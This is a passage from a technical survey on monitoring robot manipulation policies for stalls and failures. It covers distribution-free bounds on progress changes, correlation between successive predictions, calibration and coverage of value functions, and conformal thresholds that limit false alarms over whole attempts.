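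Very coarse outputs cause the opposite problem by making normal work look like a stall. *ARS* (2026) tested a reward model called LRM that rates absolute progress on 11 levels, and the rating did not change for 76.7% of the action chunks. Some of those chunks may have achieved nothing, but with steps this large, much real progress would also round to zero. Another model, R²VLM, gave no change for 79.5% of the chunks, in its case because it often repeated an early estimate for later images.

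### How much probability lies above the bound

If the change distribution is normal, 2.3% of its probability lies above the rule's bound of two standard deviations over the mean, so an alarm means that the predicted probability of being on pace is below 2.3%. For other distributions, this probability can be much larger.

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, collect the limits for several families of distributions. The most general one, Cantelli's inequality, has a short proof. Let $Z$ be the change measured in standard deviations from its mean, so that $Z$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Whenever $Z \ge v$, the ratio $(1 + vZ)/(1 + v^2)$ is at least 1, and so is its square. The probability of this event therefore cannot exceed the average of the square:

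$$P(Z \ge v) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1 + vZ}{1 + v^2}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1 + v^2}{(1 + v^2)^2} = \frac{1}{1 + v^2}$$

With $v = 2$, the limit is 20%. For any distribution with a single peak, the limit is four ninths of that, or 8.9%. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (2023), which uses this second inequality to keep the probability of collisions low, notes that it holds only beyond $\sqrt{5/3}$, or about 1.3, standard deviations. It therefore applies at two standard deviations.

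The limits also show how many standard deviations a bound needs for at most 5% of the probability to lie above it. The last column of the table applies this to the idealised 20-step window, where the change has a standard deviation of 2.31 points.

| Shape of the change distribution | Most that can lie above two standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for 5% | Longest task in which the monitor detects a complete stall |
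|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | 1.64 | 526 steps |
| Symmetric with one peak | 5.6% | 2.11 | 411 steps |
| One peak | 8.9% | 2.81 | 308 steps |
| Symmetric | 12.5% | 3.16 | 274 steps |
| Any | 20% | 4.36 | 199 steps |

A guarantee that holds for every distribution shape would thus more than halve the length of task that the monitor can handle, compared with assuming a normal distribution. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) accept a similar tradeoff. They train policies under a limit on the probability that an attempt's total cost grows too large. They bound this probability with Cantelli's inequality because it is the tightest bound that holds for every distribution when only the mean and variance are known. In their experiments, assuming a normal distribution underestimated the risk.

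The worst case can arise in an ordinary grasp. Suppose the gripper has just closed, and the wrist camera can't show clearly whether it holds anything. One second ago, the network put all its probability at 40% progress. It now puts 81% of the probability at 40% progress, as if the grasp had missed, and 19% at 50%, as if the object were secure. (This example ignores the softening of the labels.) The change distribution therefore has a probability of 0.81 at zero and 0.19 at 10 points, with a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 3.9. The upper bound is 9.7 points, which is below the expected pace of 10, so the monitor raises an alarm. Yet the network's prediction gives a 19% chance that the robot is exactly on pace and that the retry will make it release an object it had securely grasped.

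The rule can also fail to raise an alarm when the robot is making no progress. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the robot has made no progress and a 20% chance that it has dropped the object and lost 10 points. The mean change is −2 and the standard deviation is 4, which gives an upper bound of +6. If the expected pace is 5 points, there is no alarm, even though the distribution gives progress no probability. The standard deviation increases with possible losses as well as possible gains, so a possible setback can raise the upper bound.

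### Using a quantile instead

The monitor could avoid both errors by using the 95% quantile of the existing change distribution instead of the mean plus two standard deviations. This quantile is the lowest level of change with at least 95% of the probability at or below it. The monitor would raise an alarm if the quantile were below the expected pace. The predicted probability of being on pace would then be at most 5% at every alarm, whatever the shape of the distribution.

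In the uncertain grasp example, the 95% quantile is 10 points, because only 81% of the probability lies below that. This quantile equals the expected pace, so the robot continues. In the possible drop example, the quantile is zero, so the monitor raises an alarm.

For a stalled robot whose network reproduces the softened labels, the largest change in the distribution is 4 points, with a probability of one ninth. The 95% quantile is therefore 4, while the bound of 4.62 is above every possible change. With the quantile, the monitor could detect a complete stall in tasks of up to 500 steps instead of 433. The improvement is modest, and a small shift in probability can make the quantile jump by a whole two-point bin, whereas the mean and standard deviation change smoothly.

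A network can also learn a quantile directly. *SentryVLA* (2026) does this for the deviation of candidate actions, using the asymmetric loss from quantile regression with a high quantile level so that training concentrates on large deviations. It then corrects the learned quantile on held-out data, because it may be miscalibrated. A quantile taken from a progress distribution may be miscalibrated too. It accounts for the shape of the distribution, but any errors in the predicted probabilities carry over to it.

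### Two predictions from similar images

The convolution multiplies the probability of each earlier level by the probability of each current level. This is valid only if the two are independent, so that knowing the true progress a second ago would reveal nothing about the uncertainty in the current estimate. For two images of nearly the same scene, that is hard to believe. The variance of a difference is in general

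$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

and the convolution leaves out the last term. If the network places a scene 5 points too far along, it will probably make much the same error a second later. The covariance is then positive and much of the error cancels in the difference. The true spread of the change is smaller than the convolution implies, so the margin is too wide and the monitor misses stalls that it could have detected.

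The robot holding a lid above a pot shows how large the effect can be. If it freezes there, the network puts half of the probability on 30% and half on 70%, both now and a second earlier. Convolution then gives a probability of one half to no change, a quarter to a gain of 40 points and a quarter to a loss of 40 points. The upper bound is 57 points, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. But the 40-point jumps are artefacts, because the block is either in the pot or not, and whichever is true now was also true a second ago, so the change is zero in both cases.

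A 95% quantile does not help here, since it would be 40 points. The information is missing from the two predictions. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates the problem with a coin. One forecaster assumes that each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of heads. Another assumes that the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that this is heads. Their forecasts for any single toss are identical, but the probability of two tails in a row is 1/9 for the first and 1/3 for the second. Telling them apart requires evaluating joint predictions.

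Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* when they subtracted one return distribution from another to measure the effect of an action. The distribution of the difference depends on how the two returns vary together, which is unobservable in practice. They consider the case where the action is what the policy would have done anyway. The difference should then be zero, but treating the returns as independent gives it twice the variance of the return. The stalled robot is the equivalent case for the monitor, where doubling the variance multiplied the standard deviation by $\sqrt{2}$, from 1.63 to 2.31 points.

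Their alternative is to subtract matching quantiles (the median from the median, the 90% quantile from the 90% quantile), which gives the smallest spread that the two distributions allow. For the robot above the pot, this correctly gives a change of exactly zero. But it makes the upper bound too tight for a monitor. Whenever the two predictions have the same shape, the spread disappears and the rule only compares two means, so even the slightest delay triggers an alarm.

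The right margin lies in between and depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two uncertainties. If both predictions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the margin is $2\sigma\sqrt{2(1 - \rho)}$. With the softened labels and a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 4.62 to 3.27 points, just below the expected pace of a 600-step task, so the monitor could detect a complete stall after all. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.46 points, small enough to detect a stall in tasks of almost 1,400 steps. A negative correlation seems unlikely for images of the same scene, but it would require a wider margin than the convolution provides, up to 6.5 points.

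### Memory and direct comparison

One remedy is to decide which stage the robot is in before computing the change. Wang and colleagues' network keeps a memory of earlier images, which can resolve some ambiguities. When its predicted distribution still has several peaks, the method selects the one closest to the previous estimate. If the robot stalled above the pot, an estimate of 30% would then stay at 30%, and the computed change would be zero.

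Wang and colleagues compared selecting one peak with taking the median of each prediction separately, which can jump as probability shifts between peaks. On a task with medicine bottles, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes, selecting a peak reduced the average error from 6.0 to 3.3 points. On a parcel task with mistakes in only one of 196 episodes, it made almost no difference. Because the selected peak is a single number, a monitor would still need to get its margin from elsewhere. An incorrect choice of stage can also persist, because the rule favours the peak closest to the last estimate.

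The other remedy is to give one network both images and have it predict the change between them directly, which removes the need for an independence assumption. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to score how far the second image advances the task relative to the first. *ProgressFlip* (2026) predicts a distribution over the number of steps between two images. When the robot stalls, the mean of this distribution falls towards zero.

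Such a network needs more varied training data than a progress network. If every training pair came from a successful demonstration and lay 20 steps apart, the label would always be 20, and the network could learn to output 20 without using the images. The 2025 model trains on pairs with different spacings, includes each pair in reverse order, and sets the label to zero when the two images hardly differ. *ProgressFlip* also uses data from human interventions, because progress during real stalls and detours does not match the demonstrators' pace.

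The distribution that *ProgressFlip* predicts could directly supply an upper quantile of the change that accounts for the relation between the two images. But *ProgressFlip* uses only the distribution's mean, as a reward for training policies. This use doesn't establish whether the distribution is accurate in the upper tail, where a cautious alarm would need it to be.

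## What the bound assumes about calibration

The monitor calculates the upper bound on recent progress from the network's predicted probabilities. Du and colleagues write that when the bound falls below the expected pace, the robot has made a mistake "with a high probability". That is true only if the predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Suppose the network gives a 2% chance that the robot is on pace, but robots in that situation are on pace 20% of the time. Then one in five alarms in that situation will interrupt an attempt that was going well.

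Du and colleagues do not report measuring this match. They trained the value function until it converged on validation demonstrations, compared a few saved versions and kept the one with the most stable results. Their main evidence is that robots with the monitor succeeded more often. This shows that the alarms were useful, but they can be useful even when the probabilities behind them are very inaccurate, as long as failing attempts tend to score worse than sound ones.

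### Calibration and coverage

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the standard definition for a confidence $C$ and an outcome $Y$ that is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

If confidence is calibrated, 80% of attempts with a reported confidence of 80% should succeed. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group attempts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps.

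A predictor can have a calibration error near zero and still be unable to tell failures from successes. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested several confidence estimates for the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO, where about 91% of attempts succeeded. A constant prediction, equal to the success rate in earlier attempts, had the lowest calibration error, 0.017, compared with 0.062 for their own method. But when they measured how often a failed attempt received lower confidence than a successful one, the constant scored 0.5, the same as guessing, and their method scored 0.876.

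The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(C - Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(C - \eta)^2] + \mathbb{E}[\eta(1 - \eta)]$$

Here $\eta$ is the actual success rate among attempts with confidence $C$. The first term measures miscalibration, and the second is large when attempts with the same confidence have mixed outcomes. If 80% of attempts succeed, predicting 80% every time gives a Brier score of 0 + 0.16. A predictor that correctly assigns 100% to half of the attempts and 60% to the other half scores 0 + 0.12. In general, if a share $p$ of attempts succeed, always predicting $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, so a confidence estimate is useful only if it scores lower than that.

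For an upper bound, the equivalent of calibration is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value is at or below the bound. A bound set at the 95% quantile should have 95% coverage. A bound set two standard deviations above the mean should have 97.7% coverage if the change distribution is normal and calibrated.

Coverage can also be correct on average but wrong in the cases that matter. The table gives made-up results for a 95% bound checked 1,000 times during successful attempts.

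| What the robot is doing | Checks | True change above the bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through free space | 600 | 0 | 100% |
| Carrying an object | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Closing the gripper on an object | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Fitting a lid | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

Overall coverage matches the 95% target exactly, but the bound is too low half the time in both delicate phases, where a needless retry does the most harm. Calibration within each kind of state would require 95% coverage in every row. Checking this takes enough held-out data for each row, and it can't be done for every individual image because most images occur only once.

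Coverage is easy to measure on successful attempts. Once an attempt has succeeded after $T$ steps, the true change in progress over $k$ steps is $100k/T$ points by definition. Du and colleagues could have run their monitor on held-out demonstrations and counted how often the bound fell below that value. Each such case would be a false alarm if the expected pace matched the demonstration's own. (An attempt contains many checks, so its chance of at least one false alarm is higher than the rate per check.)

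A failed attempt has no $T$, so it has no true change to compare with the bound. Coverage therefore measures only false alarms. For example, a bound that always equals 100 points has perfect coverage but never detects a failure.

### The demonstrator's pace

A network can be calibrated on demonstrations but miscalibrated on the robot's own attempts. Suppose a closed gripper is rising from the table, and the wrist camera can't show whether it holds anything. In the demonstrations it always does, and the task is labeled about 60% complete at this point. The policy misses the grasp in three attempts out of ten, and when it does, it has completed only 30% of the task. The network still predicts 60% with near certainty because that is correct for every demonstration, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not change this.

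The demonstrations can also be unusually fast. For simulated object lifting, Du and colleagues generated 3,600 of them with a scripted controller that had access to the simulator's internal state, and they discarded slow grasps and any attempt with a grasping mistake. The labels therefore reflect the pace of the attempts that remained. A policy that relies on cameras may need longer and still succeed, so falling short of that pace doesn't give the probability of failure.

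Some newer work tries to make progress less dependent on elapsed time. *ProgVLA* (2026), which trains a VLA to predict progress alongside its actions, acknowledges that time-based labels assume all recordings are equally well paced. It leaves calibration tests of its progress predictions to future work. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains a distribution over progress bins and applies the usual progress labels except around retries.

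*Value as Memory* (2026) starts with $t/T$ labels and then adjusts the value function using the outcomes of attempts. This can bring the predictions closer to what the robot achieves, but it also moves the value from elapsed time towards the discounted reward for success. The value should then no longer rise by $k/T$ over $k$ steps, so a monitor would need a different expected pace.

Some evidence suggests that broader training data corrects optimistic values. In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot wiped writing off a board. A value function trained without data from human interventions overestimated the value of states in which the robot had erased only part of the writing. Adding that data lowered these estimates and made them follow the actual progress more closely.

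### Attempts that run out of time

Training on the robot's own attempts introduces another bias, truncation bias, if timeouts count as failures, as they do for Amin and colleagues. Suppose a robot drops a bowl, picks it up again and runs out of time just before placing it. Every state in the recording then receives a failure label, including the final ones, from which the robot might have succeeded within seconds. This makes the value function too pessimistic about slow attempts and recoveries. A progress network trained only on complete demonstrations does not have this bias.

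Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, reduce this bias by asking whether the robot ever reaches the goal. They define a target $l(s)$ that is −1 at the goal and 1 everywhere else, and compute the value from the next state $s'$:

$$V(s) = (1 - \gamma) + \gamma \min\{\,l(s),\, V(s')\,\}$$

Lower values are better here. A state $k$ steps before the goal has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is −0.64 at 20 steps and 0.27 at 100 steps, and it approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

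The method first computes these values from successful episodes alone. It then goes through all the episodes, using the values from the first pass in place of $l(s)$. Suppose that in successful episodes a robot carrying the bowl typically has 40 steps left, which gives a value of −0.34. When an episode times out with the robot carrying the bowl, the calculation uses −0.34 for that state instead of 1. Earlier states in the episode also receive better values, because each state's value depends on the next state's value.

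Wang, Bowden and colleagues tested this on a bowl task and a peg task in simulation, and on cloth folding with a real robot arm controlled by a human operator. Half of the episodes in each data set had timed out. They measured how often the value function correctly predicted that a robot in a successful episode would finish within the number of steps it actually took. Their method scored higher than the alternatives, including the binned value function of $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, on all three tasks. On cloth folding, it scored more than twice as high as the next best method.

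However, the method was consistently worst at recognising episodes that had timed out. Images from a hopeless attempt can resemble those from a successful one, and the second pass then gives the hopeless attempt values that are too optimistic. A monitor built on this value function would probably interrupt fewer slow attempts but miss more failures.

### Confidence in unfamiliar states

A network's confidence may not fall in unfamiliar states, so Huang and colleagues measure familiarity separately. They label every step of every successful demonstration with a random list of +1s and −1s and train a small network to predict the lists. The network can memorise the list for a state that occurs once, but if similar states occur 100 times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. The average squared size of the prediction is $1/n$ for a state that occurs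 $n$ times, so a large output indicates an unfamiliar state. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but not while the robot is lifting something.

Huang and colleagues convert this score into a probability with a two-parameter curve fitted to attempts with known outcomes, including failures. They refitted the curve for each altered version of LIBERO, where the changes were to objects, layouts, lighting or cameras. The good results on these versions depend on having labelled attempts from the new conditions, which a robot would not have when conditions first change.

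Even after refitting, some predictions were badly overconfident. When the lighting or wording changed, $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded often, but the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors heavily, was high. Huang and colleagues suspect this came from a few failures to which the method had assigned a very high chance of success, the kind a monitor most needs to catch.

Their tests on a real arm were less encouraging than they suggest when they conclude that the confidence remained informative. Over 151 attempts, the Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always predicting each task's actual success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. Nobody knows that rate exactly in advance, and about 50 attempts per task is not many, but these scores do not show that the method improves on a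 constant prediction.

Images from failed attempts may also look too familiar. *PACE* (2026) points out that a robot that repeats or undoes its work can see nearly the same images again without having made equivalent progress. On one unfinished attempt, the paper's distributional value function had an average error of 379. A correction based on completed phases of the task reduced the error to 215, but the predictions were still too high, even though the training target included a penalty for failure.

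### Measured confidence of VLAs

Zollo and Zemel ran one of the first systematic studies of calibration in VLAs. They used OpenVLA, which chooses each action by assigning probabilities to a fixed set of options in each of seven dimensions, such as sideways movement, wrist rotation and gripper opening. Their confidence estimate is the probability of the chosen option, averaged over the seven dimensions. They measured it before the robot moved, in 500 simulated attempts for each of three sets of LIBERO tasks.

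Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced the calibration error in every setting. The last column of the table is calculated from the success rates.

| Task set | Success rate | Calibration error, original / reworded | Brier score, original / reworded | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 / 0.052 | 0.150 / 0.145 | 0.142 |
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060 / 0.039 | 0.108 / 0.105 | 0.106 |
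| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 / 0.115 | 0.207 / 0.197 | 0.183 |

Rewording brings the confidence closer to the average success rate, but it hardly helps predict which attempts will fail. This may be because the first image contains little information about how the attempt will go. When Zollo and Zemel measured confidence throughout the attempts, calibration improved until about halfway and then levelled off or worsened. The gap in confidence between successful and failed attempts was also generally widest around the middle. A single calibration figure for the whole task would hide this pattern.

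The calibration error also differed by up to a factor of five between action dimensions, and no dimension was consistently best or worst. Fitting a separate correction for each dimension worked better than fitting one correction for the average. All these results come from one family of models in simulation, and they concern the probabilities of actions rather than progress.

A policy's confidence in an action may have little to do with whether the task succeeds. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of demonstrators who open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm moves. A policy that imitates them perfectly will assign 50% to each option, even if the task is certain to succeed. A predictor needs attempts with known outcomes to learn what the action probabilities imply about success.

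### Temporal-difference calibration

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train such a predictor to give a probability of success at every step. They extend the Brier score to a whole attempt by computing it separately at each time $t$:

$$\text{BS}(f, t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(f(h_t) - Y)^2\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is everything observed up to step $t$, $f(h_t)$ is the predicted probability of success, and the average is over attempts by the monitored policy $\pi$. Let $p$ be the true probability of success given $h_t$. The expected squared error for that history is then

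$$(f(h_t) - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The second term does not depend on the prediction, so the best prediction is $p$. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, its expected return from this point is also $p$. The predictor with the lowest Brier score is therefore the value function of the monitored policy. The average is over that policy's own attempts, so it does not depend on the demonstrator's pace.

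This means that methods for learning value functions can also serve for calibration. The simplest is to label every step of an attempt with its final outcome. Temporal-difference learning instead trains each prediction towards the next one, and only the last towards the outcome $y$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(f_\theta(h_t) - f_{\theta^-}(h_{t+1})\big)^2 + \big(f_\theta(h_T) - y\big)^2$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's current weights, and $\theta^-$ for an older copy that the algorithm updates only occasionally to keep training stable.

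Suppose an unusual starting position occurs in only two recorded attempts, and both succeed. A network trained on final-outcome labels would learn to predict a 100% chance of success from this position. But both attempts soon reach an ordinary grasp that occurs in 50 attempts, of which 30 succeed. Temporal-difference learning passes the grasp's 60% success rate back to the starting position, which gives a more plausible estimate than one based on two attempts.

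The table below gives Brier scores on tasks left out of the predictor's training, averaged over 21 splits of the tasks. Both versions use the same recurrent network, which takes the VLA's internal activations as input.

| Policy and setting | Final-outcome labels | Temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO | 0.172 | 0.097 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.255 | 0.218 |
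| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | 0.148 | 0.163 |

The method improved five of the six scores. On the Franka arm, where half of the attempts succeeded, a constant prediction of 50% would score 0.25. Training on final-outcome labels did worse than this, and temporal-difference learning did somewhat better. The two versions use different loss functions (cross-entropy and squared error), so some of the improvement may come from the change in loss rather than from learning from the next prediction.

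Better Brier scores did not always mean better failure detection. The chance that the predictor ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one rose from 65% to 83% for $\pi_0$ on unseen tasks but fell from 68% to 64% for UniVLA. The predictor also did not transfer between environments. A predictor trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO had a Brier score of 0.413 on the WidowX arm, much worse than always predicting 50%.

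The mathematical result describes the best possible predictor, and a trained network may be far from it. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared a model trained specifically to predict success with the value function that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns alongside its policy. Both have the same target when the reward comes only at the end and is not discounted, but the specialised model estimated it more accurately.

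Temporal-difference calibration also does not repair the progress bound, because it calibrates only the probability of eventual success. An estimated 90% chance of success can be well calibrated while the progress network is wrong about how far the robot has advanced in the last second. A monitor could instead raise an alarm when the probability of success is low, but this would be a different rule, and it requires recordings of failures.

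### Conformal correction of a predicted distribution

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to correct the coverage of a bound. In a simple version for the progress monitor, a researcher would collect 99 successful attempts by the monitored policy and pick one random moment from each. The score for each moment is the true change in progress minus the predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the 95th smallest score is 3.1, the corrected bound is the mean plus 3.1 standard deviations instead of 2.

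At a random moment in a new successful attempt, the true change then lies at or below this bound with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the shape of the distribution. This requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the new attempt and the 99 old ones would not change their joint probability. The guarantee is an average over all kinds of moments, so coverage can still be uneven, as in the made-up table. Because it applies to a single random moment, an alarm threshold for a whole attempt needs a different score.

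The calculation is harder when the true outcome is unknown because the recording stops too early. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, address this for the return distributions of reinforcement learning. They note that the quantiles a network learns may settle on the wrong distribution, so an interval between its 5% and 95% quantiles need not contain 90% of the returns. Their correction has four steps:

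1. Train a distributional value function on one part of the data.
2. For states in the other part, add up the next $k$ observed rewards and draw the rest of the return at random from the learned distribution. The result is called a pseudo-return.
3. Compute the absolute difference between each pseudo-return and the predicted average return.
4. Take a high quantile of these differences as the margin on either side of the prediction for a new state.

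Consecutive states in a recording are closely related, and states from the middle of an attempt differ from those at the start. Gan and colleagues therefore draw random samples from the held-out states, favouring those that resemble the states they want predictions for. They repeat this 50 times and combine the resulting intervals.

For a target coverage of $1 - \alpha$, they prove that with enough held-out data the coverage is at least $1 - \alpha - \Lambda$, where

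$$\Lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\mathbb{E}|\hat{w} - w|} + \sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\bar{W}_1]}$$

The first term is the average error in the sampling weights $\hat{w}$. In the second term, $\bar{W}_1$ is the distance between the learned and true return distributions in the state where they differ most, and $L$ is a limit on how concentrated the true distribution can be. Using more observed rewards reduces the second term. With $\gamma = 0.8$, using five instead of one cuts it by 36%.

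In two small artificial problems, the corrected intervals contained close to the intended 90% of returns for every $k$ from 1 to 5, while the uncorrected quantiles contained too few. The intervals widened as $k$ increased. The method also came close to 90% in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Gan and colleagues did not test it on robots or camera images.

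The theorem does not carry over directly to the value function of Du and colleagues. It assumes a discount factor below 1, whereas they set $\gamma$ to 1, so $\gamma^k$ never shrinks. It also assumes that returns vary continuously, which excludes returns counted in whole steps. This matters little for demonstrations, which all run to completion and need no pseudo-return. It matters more for attempts that run out of time, because the missing part of the return would come from the same network that needs correcting.

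Unfamiliar states remain a problem for any such correction. In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024) calibrate return quantiles to 90% coverage while training agents on simplified Atari games. They warn that conformal methods alone can be too cautious and do poorly on unfamiliar observations without further training or calibration, so they add a separate estimate of the network's uncertainty. For the progress monitor, a margin calculated from successful attempts reflects the network's errors on upright bottles and secure grasps, so it may be far too narrow or too wide once the bottle has fallen over.

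## From one check to a whole episode

The upper bound of Du and colleagues applies to a single check, but an attempt contains many checks, and one alarm interrupts it. A monitor that rarely raises a false alarm at any one check can therefore interrupt a large share of attempts that would have succeeded. Conformal prediction can limit false alarms over a whole attempt even if the predicted probabilities are inaccurate. Limiting missed failures as well requires recordings of failures.

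### How false alarms add up

Suppose the change distribution is normal and calibrated, so a robot that is exactly on pace has a 2.3% chance of setting off an alarm at each check. An attempt that lasts 400 steps, the limit in simulated object lifting, contains 20 separate windows of 20 steps. If the 20 checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{20} \approx 37\%$$

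This figure rises with the length of the attempt. A successful attempt of 150 steps contains seven such windows, which gives 15%, while a household task of 2,000 steps contains 100, which gives 90%.

In practice, the checks are correlated. If the network misjudges an unusual cup, it will probably misjudge it again a second later. False alarms then cluster in a few attempts, so fewer attempts have one than if the checks were independent. The correlation is stronger when windows overlap. A monitor that ran at every step would make about 380 checks in 400 steps, but neighbouring windows would share 19 of their 20 steps. The chance of at least one false alarm would be well below the near certainty that 380 independent checks would imply.

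An error in an image that two adjacent windows share has the opposite effect. If the network overestimates the progress in that image, the gain looks too large in the first window and too small in the next. Without any assumption about correlation, the only upper limit for 20 checks is the sum of their individual chances, 46%. The true rate for correlated checks is probably below 37%, but researchers can only find it by running the monitor on complete attempts.

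A stricter rule for each check could also keep the total false-alarm chance for 20 checks below 5%. Each check could then have a false-alarm chance of only 0.25%, which requires a threshold of 2.81 standard deviations if the distribution is normal. In the idealised 20-step window, this cuts the longest task in which the monitor can detect a complete stall from 433 steps to 308. It also requires the network's probabilities to be accurate far out in the tail, where there is little data to check them.

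### Ranking the highest scores

Conformal prediction avoids both problems by treating a whole attempt as one observation. The rule of Du and colleagues can supply the score. It raises an alarm when the shortfall from the expected pace, measured in standard deviations as $z_t = (e - m_t)/s_t$, exceeds 2. The score of the attempt is the highest $z_t$ it reaches, $M = \max_t z_t$, so an attempt has at least one alarm exactly when $M$ exceeds 2. A conformal threshold replaces the 2 with a number taken from the robot's own successes:

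1. Run the policy without interruptions until it has completed $n$ successful attempts, and record the highest score of each.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a false-alarm target $\alpha$, take the score at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold.
4. In new attempts, raise an alarm as soon as $z_t$ exceeds the threshold.

With 50 successes and a target of 5%, $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, which rounds up to 49, so the upper bound uses the 49th score. If that score is 3.4, the bound is the mean plus 3.4 standard deviations.

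The proof requires only that the new successful attempt be exchangeable with the 50 old ones. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks. It exceeds the 49th old score only if it ranks 50th or 51st, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or 3.9%. The formula uses $n+1$ because the new attempt also has a rank. Taking 95% of 50 and rounding up would give the 48th score and a false-alarm chance of 3/51, or 5.9%, which is above the 5% target.

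At a target of 5%, the method needs at least 19 successes. With 18, the threshold would be the 19th of 18 scores, so it is set to infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm.

The false-alarm guarantee no longer depends on the number of checks or the correlation between them, because each attempt's highest score already reflects both. It also holds despite errors in the bound, such as treating two similar images as independent or using the wrong demonstration length, because these distort the scores of old and new attempts alike. But such errors can make the monitor less sensitive. If the expected pace is too high for this robot, all its successful attempts score high, which raises the threshold. With a threshold of 3.4 standard deviations, the idealised monitor can detect a complete stall only in tasks of up to about 255 steps.

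### What the guarantee leaves open

The 3.9% is an average over all the sets of 50 successes the researcher might have collected. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% whenever at most one of the 50 scores falls in the top 5% of all possible scores, which happens in 28% of calibration sets. In about 3% of sets, the true rate exceeds 10%.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the monitor detects failures. If the monitor scored each attempt with a random number, the ranking argument would still hold, but the monitor would detect about 4% of failures.

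The guarantee also doesn't hold for each task separately. If the robot does ten tasks equally often, false-alarm rates of 0.5% on nine of them and 34.5% on the tenth average 3.9%. A guarantee for the tenth task requires a separate threshold, calibrated on at least 19 successes at that task.

New lighting, different cups or a retrained policy break exchangeability, and successful attempts may then score higher than they did during calibration. The demonstrations are also unsuitable for calibration if the value function was trained on them. Its predictions are more accurate on those demonstrations than on new attempts, so the threshold comes out too low.

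Retries also change the conditions, so a threshold calibrated on uninterrupted attempts covers only the first alarm. After an alarm, the object may have moved, and Du and colleagues' method steers the policy away from its earlier actions. They allowed up to 20 resets per attempt, but nearly all attempts used fewer than four.

### Bands that follow the attempt

A constant threshold has to be high enough for the noisiest phase of the task. Suppose successful attempts usually score around 2 while the robot closes its gripper and around 0.5 while it carries an object. A threshold of 3.5 may suit the grasp, but if the robot drops the object while carrying it, the score could rise to 2 without triggering an alarm.

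A conformal band uses a different threshold at each step. In a simple version, the researcher divides the successful attempts into two groups. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ and the typical spread $w_t$ at every step. For each attempt in the second group, the researcher finds the largest deviation from the average, measured in units of the spread, and ranks these deviations as before. If the selected deviation is $q$, the threshold at step $t$ is

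$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q\,w_t$$

With $q = 2.5$ and a spread of 0.2 during carrying and 0.6 during the grasp, the thresholds are 1.0 and 3.5. The guarantee still covers the whole attempt, because the ranking uses each attempt's largest deviation. However, the band depends on elapsed time. If the robot reaches the cup two seconds later than usual, the monitor compares the robot's noisy grasp with the low threshold for carrying.

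*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used such a band in its monitor, FAIL-Detect. Of the several scores tested, the most consistent measured how unusual the camera images and robot state were compared with successful recordings. With the best score for each task, balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm) averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot.

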